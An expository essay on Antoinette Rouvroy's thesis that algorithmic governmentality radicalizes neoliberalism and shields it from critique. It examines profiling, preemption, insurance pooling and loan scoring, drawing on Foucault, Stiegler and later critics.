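# Antoinette Rouvroy on algorithmic governmentality as a radicalization of neoliberalism

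## What Rouvroy means by algorithmic governmentality and neoliberalism

Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher at the University of Namur, studies what happens when governments and companies steer people's conduct by processing large amounts of data. She calls this algorithmic governmentality, and she argues that it pushes capitalism and neoliberalism further and protects them from whatever could put them in crisis.

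Rouvroy takes her meaning of "neoliberalism", one of many, from the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who used the word for a way of governing that extends market competition to all of life and treats each person as an enterprise. The main statement of her thesis, in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique* (Rouvroy, 2016), takes up seven pages, and the full title ends in a question mark. Most of her texts are in French, and the quotations from them are translations.

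### From genetic tests to big data

Before turning to data, Rouvroy wrote her doctoral thesis, *A Critique of Genetic Enlightenment* (Rouvroy, 2006), on genetic testing and what insurers and employers might do with the results. It described two promises that had begun to reinforce each other. Enthusiasts for genetics promised to make each person's health risks visible and calculable. Neoliberal reformers promised that private health insurance and a smaller welfare state would set people free. Together, these promises made a future of widespread testing, genetically informed premiums and increasingly private insurance seem settled. Both supporters and opponents of letting insurers use genetic information argued with that future in mind.

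The thesis became a book, *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance*, published in hardback in 2008. A reviewer for the Progress Educational Trust took from it that genetic technologies supported arguments for dismantling the welfare state.

Big data raised a similar problem without the biology. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, a reworked interview, Rouvroy (2016) recounts how she turned to it. She recalls thinking that the central issue was what automated statistics does to norms and obedience across a whole society, rather than the threat to personal data, which people at the time saw as one of the main dangers of the internet. New ways of detecting and scoring people's propensities seemed to her to be a new form of government in Foucault's sense.

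### Foucault's forms of power

Governmentality is Foucault's word for the ways of thinking and techniques people use to steer the conduct of others or themselves, both within the state and well beyond it. Foucault distinguished several forms of power that have overlapped in European history. Under sovereign power, the ruler could put subjects to death or let them live. Disciplinary power, used in barracks, schools and prisons, trains individuals until they internalize the norm. Biopower administers the life of a population, monitoring births, deaths, sickness and productivity in order to make it thrive. Rouvroy holds that algorithmic governmentality comes after these forms without completely replacing them.

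Algorithmic governmentality most closely resembles a narrower concept in Foucault, the security apparatus. Law forbids and discipline prescribes, whereas security works on the surroundings in which things happen. His example was grain. A government that fears famine can forbid hoarding and cap prices, or it can take the security approach, letting grain circulate and counting on high prices to draw in supplies. Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns developed the comparison in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), the paper that gave algorithmic governmentality its standard form. In the English translation, *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, they call their subject "quite close to what Foucault already had in mind".

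In his 1979 lectures on neoliberalism, Foucault drew heavily on the Chicago economist Gary Becker. Becker analysed schooling, training and health as investments in "human capital", the stock of abilities from which a person draws future income. On this view a wage is a return on capital, and the worker is a small firm that manages itself. Foucault saw that marriage, child-rearing and crime could also be analysed as matters of investment and return. He remarked that even a person's genes could count as part of the stock, which is roughly where Rouvroy's first book begins. He also concluded that people who respond predictably to incentives are easy to govern, because a government can change their behaviour by changing the incentives, without having to reform their character.

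### Three stages, and one book recommendation

Rouvroy and Berns define algorithmic governmentality as a kind of rationality that rests on automatically collecting, aggregating and analysing massive amounts of data to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour in advance. They split it into three stages, which merge in practice and work better because they do. Rouvroy gives the example of an online bookshop that recommends a title to a customer because people who bought the same books also bought that one. The example comes from her October 2014 talk in Paris, printed with the discussion that followed in Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*.

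Algorithmic governmentality begins with data collection. A shop records a customer's purchases, and perhaps the pages she looked at and left. Companies, governments and scientists all gather data like this by default, before settling how they will use it. Rouvroy and Berns observe that people abandon this data more than they hand it over. The data isn't stolen, but consent means little when nobody yet knows what it will be used for.

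The shop records only the account, the item and the date. It has no record that the book was a present for a sick uncle, or that the uncle hated it. Rouvroy calls such traces, stripped of context and meaning so that a machine can calculate with them, raw data, and she stresses that people make them raw. In the Paris talk, she describes how data scientists clean the records and remove their ties to particular lives. This leaves signals in Umberto Eco's sense, which are calculable precisely because they mean nothing in themselves. For her, the belief that raw data simply arise from the world is part of the ideology of big data.

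The next step is data mining, in which software searches many customers' purchases for correlations. Nobody has to guess beforehand that people who buy gardening manuals also buy Swedish crime novels. The result is a profile, a statistical pattern of behaviour drawn from many people's data, which the shop then applies to one of them. The customer does not know the pattern and usually cannot find it out. Other institutions use profiles of the potential fraudster, the potential terrorist or the promising pupil. In *La vie n'est pas donnée*, Rouvroy (2017) remarks that a profile "is nobody", although it spares those who use it from facing actual persons.

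Finally the shop acts on the pattern, and the novel appears on the customer's screen. The shop has changed her surroundings a little, without giving her an order or an argument. Whether or not she clicks, the shop has another trace to collect. The same sequence can end in a loan, a decision to operate or an insurance premium.

The customer never has to say, or even work out, what she would like to read. This is what Rouvroy means when she writes that such systems go around the subject. By a subject she means a person who can give an account of herself, hold back from what she could do, and imagine things being different. Rouvroy and Berns claim only that power no longer addresses people mainly through their understanding and their will. They deny that people are reducible to networks of data or wholly controlled by their devices.

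### What older statistics did differently

In the 1830s, the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet built his "social physics" around the average man, whom he treated as a yardstick and an ideal as well as a description. Older statistics of this kind required people to agree on categories before they could start counting. Somebody has to decide who is unemployed before anyone can publish an unemployment rate, and a trade union that dislikes the rate can attack the definition. Rouvroy and Berns take this point from Alain Desrosières, the historian of statistics to whose memory they dedicate the paper. Desrosières saw a statistic as the fragile result of conventions about which cases to treat as equivalent, which people could always reopen.

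Data mining reverses the usual order of hypothesis and data. In an interview with the Green European Journal, Rouvroy said the idea is "to generate hypotheses and classification criteria from the data". Analysts no longer test a guess about why people behave as they do. They need only a correlation that predicts well enough, and can put off asking about causes, perhaps permanently.

Taken literally, the contrast is too sharp. Rouvroy and Berns write at one point that these uses of statistics no longer rest on any convention, but Rouvroy (2017), in *Penser le sujet comme puissance*, explains why that cannot be quite right. Programmers have to set how strong a correlation must be before the software counts it. If nobody cleans the data and sets such thresholds, the software fits its model to noise, and the patterns it produces mean about as much as the animals one sees in clouds. In the bookshop,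 too, someone decided that purchases matter and that success means more sales. These decisions are conventions, but hardly anyone outside the firm sees them now, so the output looks like a plain fact about readers. Rouvroy and Berns's argument is much stronger when they write, as they often do, that the new statistics "seem" to capture social reality directly.

### Preemption

Rouvroy says algorithmic governmentality operates by preemption, which she defines in the reworked interview as arranging things so that something merely possible is certain to happen or cannot happen. If a car cannot exceed the speed limit, for example, the driver can no longer break the limit and argue the case before a judge.

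Preemption targets what Rouvroy calls the excess of the possible over the probable, meaning whatever could happen but isn't captured by any calculation of probability. An actuary estimates how many houses will burn down next year and accepts that nobody can say which. In the Paris talk, she argues that algorithmic government targets this remaining uncertainty. She relates this to the sociologist Luc Boltanski's distinction between the world, where anything may happen, and reality, the part of the world that institutions have made manageable.

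The book recommendation is a weak example of preemption in Rouvroy's strict sense, since customers often ignore recommendations. Her more striking example is an Amazon patent on dispatching goods before the customer has completed the order. But the patent doesn't show that Amazon does this, and the customer could still return the parcel. Preemption in this sense is better understood as a limit that real systems approach to very different degrees. Her definition gives no way to measure how close any of them comes.

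### The 2016 article

Rouvroy had already developed these concepts when she addressed capitalism and neoliberalism directly in an article published in November 2016. It appeared in an issue of the online philosophy journal *La Deleuziana* on life and number. Benoît Dillet translated it into English as *Algorithmic governmentality*, and Paolo Vignola into Italian as *La governamentalità algoritmica*. In the abstract, Rouvroy asks "what is completely new in algorithmic governmentality compared to capitalism and neoliberalism?" and promises only "preliminary, temporary and definitively uncertain intuitions" in reply. Shapiro (2019), in *Foucault, Neoliberalism, Algorithmic Governmentality, and the Loss of Liberal Culture*, notes that Foucault already knew a similar objection, that neoliberalism was merely liberalism repeated.

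The first part concerns capitalism, where Rouvroy sees mostly continuity. She adopts a definition from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, for whom capitalism is a "liberation of flows in a deterritorialised field". It detaches things from the places and relationships that gave them meaning and sets them circulating. The production of raw data does the same to the traces of people's lives. Rouvroy connects this with a managerial habit of pursuing numbers instead of working out projects, until the only project left is to keep data and money moving. She also borrows Guattari's idea of signs that have effects without meaning anything to anyone, such as the columns of stock-exchange prices. People can respond to such signs without thinking about them, much as a daydreaming driver responds to the road.

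If capitalism is defined as stripping away context so that things can flow, then raw data are capitalist more or less by definition. Someone who defines capitalism by private ownership and wage labour will want a further argument about who owns the data and who profits, which the article does not contain.

In the second part, on neoliberalism, Rouvroy describes what is new about algorithmic government. She recalls that the aim of biopower was to manage and multiply life. Algorithmic government is not concerned with life as such, or with ageing, exhaustion or death, and operates in a perpetual present made of successive "nows". It does not require individuals to answer for what they do, but it still shapes them by scattering each one across many profiles and putting them all in a competition that is not limited by any shared norm of merit or need.

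Rouvroy discusses neoliberalism less than the article's title suggests. She mentions Becker's human capital once, as an illustration of neoliberal biopower, and doesn't explain it. The passages she quotes from Foucault on biopower date from 1976, three years before his lectures on Becker. By 1979, he was describing neoliberal government in almost the same terms she uses for algorithmic government, which leaves the inner person alone and works on the surroundings. This looks like a real break from his 1976 account, but on his later account algorithms provide the tools for an older ambition, which fits the word "radicalisation" rather better than a clean break would. In the reworked interview, Rouvroy herself says that the algorithmic turn does not break with neoliberal policies and gives them particularly powerful tools.

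Rouvroy concludes with a single paragraph in the conditional mood, saying that algorithmic governmentality "would be" both a radicalisation and an immune strategy of capitalism and neoliberalism. It would purge them of whatever could interrupt or divert them, namely the world, life and subjects. She argues that a government without any of these is "uninhabited and uninhabitable", and that people should limit its spread.

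Rouvroy drops most of the caution in later texts, though not all at once. In *Penser le sujet comme puissance* she states that algorithmic processes prolong and intensify a mode of government that one could equally call neoliberal or "liberal-authoritarian". In *Gouverner hors les normes*, a talk to psychoanalysts, Rouvroy (2017) keeps the image of an immune system but has it protect digital reality, with no mention of capitalism. In the interview with the Green European Journal she calls today's hyper-individualism "the result of neoliberalism" without qualification. She is boldest in *La vie n'est pas donnée*, where she states outright that the algorithmic neutralisation of life "immunises" capitalism and neoliberalism, although the essay as a whole sets out to test a hypothesis. Her footnote to the word "neoliberalism" refers back to the uncertain intuitions of 2016.

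## How data-driven government intensifies markets and competition

Rouvroy's claim that algorithmic governmentality radicalises capitalism starts from the idea that data are stripped of their context before anyone uses them. Suppose an insurer fits a customer's car with a black box that records speed, braking, cornering and night driving. If the customer brakes hard at 6:04 because a child has run into the road, the box records the stop but not the child. Because the record leaves out the child, the insurer can compare that stop with millions of others.

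### Signals and flows

Data stripped of context in this way match Deleuze and Guattari's definition of capitalism as the freeing of flows. Rouvroy adds that the remaining signals do not fit easily into any of the kinds of sign distinguished by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. She says they do not resemble their object, as a portrait does, and are not connected to it physically, as smoke is to fire, or by convention, as a word is. The claim about physical connection looks wrong, since the car's braking caused the entry in the box just as fire causes smoke. It holds only in a weaker form, which is that an insurer with a million such entries does not need to trace any of them back to the road.

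Rouvroy takes her account of what signals do to people from Guattari, by way of the sociologist Maurizio Lazzarato. Lazzarato uses the term "social subjection" for the way capitalism gives people roles, such as doctor, child or teacher, in which they recognise themselves. "Machinic enslavement" operates below the level of roles. It makes perceptions, emotions and reflexes function as parts of a machine, so that people become relays that pass information on or hold it up. "Enslavement" sounds more dramatic than the French *asservissement*, which engineers also use for servo control, the kind of feedback by which a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If a dashboard beeps at every sharp corner and the driver starts to brake earlier without thinking about it, the driver is part of such a feedback loop.

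Rouvroy's complaint that managers pursue numbers instead of projects draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that making something has a definite beginning and a foreseeable end. An office that exists to raise a figure has no such end, because the figure can always be higher. Quantification becomes, in Rouvroy's words, "a project in itself". That may well be how it looks to a nurse with targets to meet, but it is a poor description of a company whose owners want the money. Rouvroy came closer to recognising the profit motive in her interview with the Green European Journal, where she said that industrial interests determine what algorithms optimise.

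The media scholar Maxime Ouellet supplies much of the economics that Rouvroy's article lacks. In *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), he argues that platforms charge a kind of rent on human communication. They turn what users say and do into data, which they can sell or which investors value as an asset. Ouellet compares this with Marx's account of labour, in which capital reduces many kinds of concrete work to quantities of abstract labour. His account helps explain why stripped data are worth money. The definition of capitalism as freed flows does not, because a public cancer registry also strips and circulates data without selling anything.

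### Competition between strangers

Rouvroy argues that the many profiles software attaches to a person never place that person in a group whose members would recognise one another. People targeted by ethnic profiling, by contrast, know what they have in common and can fight the profiling together. People profiled by software have no such group, so each enters alone into what Rouvroy calls "absolute" competition, which has no shared norms.

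These people compete only in the sense that some institution ranks them against each other for a job, a loan or a low insurance premium. Shopkeepers usually know who their rivals are, but these people don't. In *Penser le sujet comme puissance*, Rouvroy observes that an online bookshop's customer will never meet the people who liked the same books, and calls such a person "a multitude but without others".

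The claim about norms is harder to defend, because Rouvroy has also said something close to the opposite. She told the Green European Journal that today's hyper-individualism consists in evaluating "the merits and needs of everyone in high definition", so that everyone pays for what they do. An insurer that charges careless drivers more is applying an old standard of merit. The two statements are compatible if the missing norm is a common one that people have debated and could change. Drivers have not debated how much taking a corner sharply should add to their premiums.

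### Does profiling end insurance?

Rouvroy's most concrete example of this is insurance. In the reworked interview, she says that every society has its own ways of handling uncertainty, which also hold it together. In an actuarial society, groups of policyholders or the state share the cost of bad luck. Big data would make it possible to assign each person a "real cost" in advance, without first sorting people into risk classes. She calls the result a post-actuarial society and says it can do without solidarity between individuals.

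Rouvroy gave the Green European Journal the example of premature death. An algorithm can treat what people eat, whom they associate with and whether they watch films all night as signals equivalent to medical ones. Once the algorithm detects a pattern, the insurer treats the customer as having already "contracted" the risk and may cancel their life insurance. Rouvroy concludes that risk pooling ends and that the idea of risk "completely disappears".

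An invented example shows how much that conclusion requires. Suppose that 1,000 people can expect 10 losses of 100,000 euros between them next year. An insurer that cannot tell their risks apart charges each of them 1,000 euros, if we leave out its costs and profit. New data then reveal that 100 of them each have a 5% chance of a loss. Those 100 can expect five of the losses, and the other 900 the remaining five.

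| What the insurer knows | Premium in euros | Number of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate | 1,000 for everyone | 10, give or take 3.1 |
| Who belongs to the high-risk group | 5,000 for 100 people, about 556 for 900 | 10, give or take 3.1 |
| Exactly who will have a loss | 100,000 for 10 people, nothing for 990 | 10, with no uncertainty |

The "give or take" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically falls from the expected one, assuming the losses are independent.

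With profiling, the 900 save about 444 euros each and the 100 pay 4,000 more each, a shift of 400,000 in all. Competition between companies now turns strangers into real rivals. If one company offers the 900 a policy at 556, a competitor that still charges everybody 1,000 will lose them and have to charge the remaining 100 people 5,000 each.

But profiling hardly reduces the uncertainty. About 95 of the 100 high-risk people will have no loss. Since nobody knows which 95, all 100 still have a reason to pool their risk. Insurance would end only with perfect foresight, when the 10 people who will have a loss would each have to pay 100,000 euros to receive 100,000.

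Even if a company calculated a separate probability for each of the 1,000 people and charged each a different premium, it could still pool their losses, as long as the probabilities were not all 0 or 1. This contradicts the suggestion by the sociologists Cevolini and Esposito, in *From pool to profile* (2020), that algorithms might divide customers into "segments of one" and that this would almost automatically end risk-pooling. To abolish risk, the company would have to predict individual events, and Rouvroy offers no evidence that any company can. In the same interview, she says that neutralising uncertainty does not mean eradicating it, which she thinks is probably impossible.

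Rouvroy can be read more charitably. She also says that people stop tolerating the idea that some misfortune is beyond calculation, which could happen long before anyone can foresee who will fall ill. She told the Green European Journal that the wish to be governed only by oneself, and "a kind of hate of the average", go back to the 1960s and 1970s. Sharing risk can also feel unjust. Cevolini and Esposito give the example of a careful young man whose insurer charges him more because other young men crash.

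How much solidarity profiling removes depends on what one means by solidarity. In a later article, *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?*, Cevolini and Esposito (2025) use a distinction from Lehtonen and Liukko. Under "chance solidarity", people pay according to their own risk and share only the losses that come from chance. In other schemes, people at low risk subsidise people at high risk, or the rich pay more than the poor. In the invented example, profiling removes the subsidy for the 100 but leaves chance solidarity intact. Rouvroy is therefore right that profiles can destroy a form of solidarity, and an important one for anyone who cannot pay 5,000 euros, but wrong that risk has to disappear with it.

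### What insurers have done so far

Between 2020 and 2024, Cevolini and Esposito interviewed people from private insurers, public sickness funds and software providers, among others. The 20 interviews were mostly about car, health and life insurance. They also analysed a dataset from a company that sells car insurance with a tracking device. They report that insurers were at first thrilled by the prospect of matching each premium to an individual's risk, but then realised that this would undermine their business. So far, they write, the practice has been "less disruptive than expected". Insurers still set premiums mainly from traditional statistical variables, such as age and place of residence.

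The tracking data are mostly used to reward drivers with high scores, who get vouchers, discounts or cashback. A low score doesn't raise the premium, except where national rules allow insurers to base premiums on it.

This is good evidence against the claim that pooling has already died, although 20 interviews cannot show how every insurer sets its prices. An insurer that relies on rewards can still split the pool. Cevolini and Esposito remark that withholding a reward is already a kind of penalty. The insurer in the example could set its standard premium at 5,000 euros and give 900 people a discount of 4,444, which would split the pool without raising anyone's premium for a bad score.

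Setting a premium by an accurate prediction can also make the prediction wrong or lose the insurer a customer. A customer can infer the company's forecast from her premium. If it is very low, she may buy the policy and then drive more recklessly, or decide that she doesn't need insurance at all. If it is very high, she may want cover but be unable to afford it. Insurers therefore have commercial reasons, apart from any technical limit, to stop well short of what Rouvroy describes.

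Rouvroy does not object to all personalised premiums. She told the Green European Journal that adjusting them to a person's driving can be positive, whereas adjusting them to what someone buys at the supermarket is "highly problematic". She gives no principle for the distinction, but it may rest on causation. A review of insurance discrimination summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sorts past disputes into those over pure stereotypes, those over correlations without a causal link, and those over real causes of loss from which a society had nonetheless chosen to protect people. Bad driving causes accidents, while supermarket purchases usually only correlate with something else.

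Insurers have a strong incentive to use such correlations anyway. Cevolini and Esposito mention research in which paying bills on time was an excellent predictor of careful driving. They expect that the law will probably have to settle whether companies may rely on findings like this. If it does, the competition will have a limit that people can argue about.

Insurance has long encouraged people to start new ventures, because others share the loss if they fail. Cevolini and Esposito (2022) fear that behavioural pricing in car insurance could leave people alone with their own risks and make them more hesitant to try new things. This would be milder than the end of insurance, but insurers could bring it about with the tools they already have, without perfect prediction.

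Rouvroy makes a similar argument about ordinary prices. In *Penser le sujet comme puissance*, she describes looking for a cheap flight to Pisa. One airline charges 100 euros and another charges 110. When she returns to the first, the fare has gone up to 105. She assumes that other people are buying, and the natural reflex is to book at once. She sees this as personalisation, because digital tracking lets a seller estimate each customer's sensitivity to price.

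The story doesn't establish that the airline set fares individually. It may have sold some seats and raised the fare for everyone. Rouvroy adds that someone who books three days ahead is more captive than someone who books three months ahead, but an airline can exploit that by knowing only how far ahead a customer is booking. Evidence of individual pricing would be a case in which the airline quoted two people different fares for the same flight at the same moment because of what it knew about them.

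### More neoliberalism, or something else?

Rouvroy argues that algorithmic governmentality differs fundamentally from neoliberal biopower, but denies that it breaks with neoliberal policies. Both claims can be true if the policies stay the same and the technique changes. A government that wanted citizens to bear their own costs used to have to persuade them to take responsibility, or change their incentives and wait for them to respond. With profiles, an institution can assign those costs to people without them having to do anything.

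Behavioural insurance fits the older technique better. Companies send customers a score with personal advice on how to raise it, and reward those who make the effort. Cevolini and Esposito see a renewed emphasis on individual responsibility for losses, but report that it is unclear whether customers will engage with the apps or change their habits permanently. The customer is still Foucault's entrepreneur of the self, looking after her own stock of health or skill, and the scheme fails if she ignores it. The evidence so far from insurance, the field Rouvroy chose as her example, therefore favours continuity with the older technique.

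In *Neoliberalism Against Society?*, Mavelli and Cerella (2024) centre their account on people's willing participation. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought the rules of a free society grow spontaneously out of the market. They argue that digital societies also grow out of the market, but that companies design their rules in code. Platforms map and amplify what users want, and users exploit themselves voluntarily. Someone who presses a "Like" button expresses herself freely and hands over data with the same click. Rouvroy thinks instead that algorithms act on impulses before people can turn them into desires. Mavelli and Cerella's account more easily explains why people keep coming back to platforms they know are tracking them.

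Mavelli and Cerella's main case is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended self-harm material to her, and the coroner concluded that such material probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". They argue that the platforms amplified a desire that was not simply her own, and they interpret the safety features that platforms later introduced as an improved way of governing desire. If promoting and blocking harmful material both support the theory, it is hard to see what a platform could do that would count against it.

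Shapiro reads Rouvroy as describing a new phase of neoliberalism. In the earlier phase, people invested in themselves and learned the rules of a fairly constant game. Now the rules keep changing, experience is worth little, and endless consumption replaces investment. Shapiro's example, from the journalist Charles Duhigg, is the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Pregnancy disrupts shopping habits, and Shapiro says Target scattered the goods that pregnant customers needed around the store so that these customers would walk down aisles they normally ignored.

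This is partly true of shopping, where a firm gains when its customers are slightly confused. It doesn't apply to insurance, because the insurer gains when customers learn what affects their scores. A driver who receives a score every month, for example, can learn that gentle braking raises it. Shapiro also suggests that the spread of algorithmic platforms may have helped neoliberalism survive the 2008 financial crisis, but the main evidence for this is that the two happened at about the same time.

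Ouellet instead traces algorithmic government to the large corporation. In this account, twentieth-century managers increasingly replaced market relations with direct control over their surroundings. Marketing departments learned to watch consumers and shape their habits so that people would buy what factories overproduced. Cybernetics, the post-war science of control through feedback, provided a theory for this kind of control, and American military spending paid for much of the early work on computing. Ouellet considers today's platforms hierarchies, although they look like open markets, because the company's algorithms coordinate everyone on them.

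If Ouellet is right, users compete with one another inside a system whose owner faces little competition. Rouvroy similarly told the Green European Journal that a few companies hold data outside democratic control and are becoming far more powerful than states, and that the European Union needs strong competition law. Her support for competition law suggests that she wants less competition between people but more between the firms that rank them.

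## How the system is said to become immune to critique

Rouvroy wants competition law to restrain the companies that hold the data. People can demand this only if they can see what those companies do and object to it, and she doubts that they still can. In her view, algorithmic government protects capitalism and neoliberalism by hiding whatever could interrupt or divert them, which she calls an immunity strategy.

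### The argument in six steps

Rouvroy compresses the argument into one paragraph at the end of the 2016 article. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Capitalism and neoliberalism change course only when a crisis interrupts or diverts them.
2. Such crises come from the world, where things happen that nobody planned; from life, which brings births and deaths at inconvenient times; and from subjects, who can hold back or imagine something else.
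3. Algorithmic government replaces the world with flows of digital data, so an event that leaves no data does not count.
4. It takes no notice of life.
5. It goes around subjects, because it works on profiles and surroundings without asking people for their reasons.
6. It therefore rids capitalism and neoliberalism of everything that could put them in crisis.

The sixth step does not follow from the others, because ignoring something doesn't stop it from happening. A bank whose software has no variable for epidemics will still lose money when an epidemic puts its borrowers out of work, and it may lose more because it made no provision for one.

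Rouvroy answers that the system neutralises uncertainty without abolishing it. In the reworked interview, she explains that neutralising uncertainty only means keeping unforeseen events from entering speech or action. The epidemic still comes, but nobody treats it as a reason to change how banks lend. On this reading, the system is immune to criticism but not to disaster, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

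In *La vie n'est pas donnée*, Rouvroy compares the process to vaccination with a weakened virus. The system constantly takes in small changes, such as new data and refined profiles, which protect the status quo against any real change.

### Stiegler's reply

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who organised the seminar where Rouvroy gave her 2014 Paris talk, admired her analysis but thought the system she described would destroy itself. In their published discussion, he borrows an example from Frédéric Kaplan. Google makes money from language, but its services wear away the differences within and between languages. If that went on long enough, Google would have no language left to exploit.

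Stiegler's other example is the financial crisis of 2008. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress that he had been wrong to trust the automated models, which rested on only about twenty years of data. Stiegler explains the mistake with Kant's distinction between the understanding, which analyses and can be automated, and reason, which sets aims. He argues that the banks' reason had declined even as their understanding grew. He therefore wanted to keep the machines but build tools that would let people interrupt them and interpret the results.

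The 2008 crisis is good evidence against a literal reading of the sixth step, since finance's heavy reliance on calculation helped cause the crisis rather than prevent it. Stiegler's prediction about jobs has been less accurate. He expected robots to destroy wages and therefore demand, said the next ten years would be terrifying, and claimed that Amazon was about to replace everybody with machines. Ten years later, Amazon still employed well over a million people.

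Rouvroy largely agreed with him. She accepted that the system was irrational in Kant's sense and added the human body as a source of resistance. Illness and suffering happen to people whether or not anyone can digitise them, and they let people feel for one another. She also remarked that the critical thinkers of the 1960s help diagnose the problem but perhaps not find a way out. Deleuze and Guattari attacked rigid hierarchies, but the new form of power has few of them.

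### How a refused loan escapes criticism

In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) takes from Foucault the idea that critique challenges the categories people use to judge, instead of judging by them. A loan applicant who complains that the bank has recorded her salary wrongly still accepts its categories. She practises critique if she says that a bank has no business judging her by her neighbours.

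Rouvroy uses the loan example in both the interview and *La vie n'est pas donnée*. A lender used to look at an applicant's job, finances and family. With big data, it can look instead at default rates among people who live in the same kind of neighbourhood, use the same kind of shops or visit certain online forums. Nobody knows why these things correlate with default. Rouvroy says default begins to look like something people catch, as early death does in her insurance example.

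She gives several reasons why such a decision becomes hard to critique. One is that the data are, in her word, "amnesic" about the conditions that produced them. People in the applicant's neighbourhood may default more often because a factory closed, or because banks there have long charged more. The lender's records contain the addresses and missed payments but not these causes, so the software treats the result of an injustice as a neutral fact about the area.

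In the interview, Rouvroy gives two more examples of this. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, software trained on that fact will recommend men for them. In Boston, an app called Street Bump used people's phones to detect potholes, but residents of poor districts had fewer smartphones, so the city repaired less there. She argues that justice would require asking how the facts came about and changing the conditions if they were unfair.

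This mechanism is real, but criticism remains possible. Rouvroy herself writes that it is "now well known" that algorithms reproduce and sometimes amplify social prejudice. This became well known because people reconstructed the missing context, which is harder than reading it from a record.

The profile is also hard to challenge because it matches no group that anyone recognises. The bank may have grouped the applicant with 4,000 others who buy from the same discount chain and read the same forum on debt. Unlike people targeted by ethnic profiling, they don't know they have anything in common.

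Her example fits this claim unevenly. Shoppers and forum readers may be scattered, but a lender that relies on neighbourhoods is grouping people who live near each other, and neighbourhoods have long been a basis for collective action. When American banks refused loans to whole districts, a practice known as redlining, residents organised against it, and in the 1970s they helped to win federal laws on mortgage disclosure and lending in poor areas.

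People can also form a group after the software has sorted them. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how YouTube users came to suspect that the site was withdrawing advertising income from LGBTQ+ videos. They compared notes on Twitter and Patreon, worked out what the system seemed to be doing, and supported the people affected. The study calls such groups temporary "counterpublics", a term from the philosopher Nancy Fraser for places where people outside the dominant public hold their own debates. Unlike the 4,000 borrowers, however, these users already shared an identity and could see their income fall.

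Research on borders gives Rouvroy more support. Marie Petersmann and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche's *On Phantom Publics, Clusters, and Collectives* examines digital border controls and describes how the software sorts people into shifting "clusters" that are hard to represent stably or recognize as social groups. Travellers can hardly organize with others in their cluster when it may have changed by the following week. *Lecture I* (2024), on governing what it calls the Algorithmic City, likewise argues that algorithmic governance can deny people the shared experience that collective action depends on. But it adds that "affordances are not guarantees" and that people can counteract this tendency.

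Rouvroy's third reason is that the norm works through people's surroundings, so they may never notice it. The bank shows readers of the debt forum a higher rate, or doesn't show them the offer, but no law forbids them to borrow. As with the car that cannot exceed the speed limit, they have nothing to disobey and so nothing to dispute before a judge. Rouvroy adds that those who run such systems would prefer people not to know about their profiles, because people who know the criteria may change their behaviour and spoil the results.

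This works better when the bank never shows someone an offer, because she then has no reason to complain. An applicant the bank rejects knows that something has happened to her and may well ask why.

Finally, Rouvroy argues that a learning system turns its failures into improvements. Suppose the bank lends to the applicant despite a poor score and she repays every instalment. Her repayment is evidence against the score, but the bank adds it to the data and the model becomes a little more accurate. Rouvroy calls this "backward performativity" because every outcome, whether or not it fits the profile, helps to refine the system and seems to validate its method.

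But if the bank turns her down, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Suppose it rejects 100 people because the model predicts that 30 of them would default. Even if the model is right, 70 good borrowers leave without a loan and the bank records no mistake. If only 10 would have defaulted, the records would look the same. In a footnote about security systems, Rouvroy similarly says that the share of false alarms is impossible to assess. "Impossible" goes too far, since a bank could lend to a random few of the people it would normally reject and see whether they repay. Without such a test, though, nobody sees the wrongful rejections, and this protects the model from critique more than the mechanism Rouvroy emphasises does.

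Correcting errors also does not change the bank's aim. Even perfect predictions of default would not settle whether people from poor districts should pay more for credit. The vaccine comparison works best here, because engineers can respond to every complaint about accuracy without that question ever coming up.

### Harder, impossible or intended

Rouvroy conflates three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that critique has become harder. In *The end(s) of critique* she asks what makes it "so difficult to practice", and in *La vie n'est pas donnée* she says that algorithms make prejudices harder to identify and contest. The loan example supports this claim well.

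Elsewhere she says that critique has become impossible. In the 2013 chapter she writes that "there is just no space nor time for contesting", even if everything became transparent to everybody. If she meant this literally, a single successful challenge would refute it, and there have been many disputes. Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke, in *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), follow controversies ranging from mass surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal in Britain to predictive policing in the United States. Algorithmic government as they describe it is dispersed and messy, much less smooth than Rouvroy's system, and attempts to control it meet friction and refusal.

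She could reply that these disputes take place outside the system, in courts and newspapers. She does say in her chapter that resistance must come from outside, and she defends legal procedure on this ground, because a trial is slow and makes people give reasons. But her claim would then be only that software does not criticise itself, which would surprise few people.

The word "strategy" also suggests that someone wants this immunity. In the interview, Rouvroy says that the deep purpose of algorithmic government is probably to spare people a confrontation with the world, but also that algorithms have no political programme and make no choices. She told Stiegler that big data and profiling were symptoms of a kind of laziness in thinking. *La vie n'est pas donnée* comes closest to identifying who wants the immunity. It says that most algorithms now serve predatory interests that "think" they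 are immunising themselves against obstacles.

None of this shows a plan to protect capitalism, since a bank that only wanted quick, cheap decisions would produce all the effects in the loan example. Foucault held that power can follow a recognisable strategy that no individual designed, and Rouvroy's word makes most sense when read this way. To show intention in the ordinary sense, she would need evidence such as an internal memo showing that a lender chose obscure criteria because customers could not object to them.

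Rouvroy also qualifies the thesis in a way that is hard to reconcile with its strongest version. At the end of *La vie n'est pas donnée*, she writes that everything depends on the technical settings, and that these settings are political. The same algorithms could make people more sensitive to unusual cases and to other possible futures, if people wanted that. "The problem is on our side," she says, not with the machines.

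Rouvroy therefore thinks critics now have to do more than expose the prejudices in human categories, because the software is supposed to work without them. They have to find out where the sensors are, which data trained the model, who supervised it, and how strong a correlation had to be before it counted. This requires access to the system, which people in Europe have been going to court to get.

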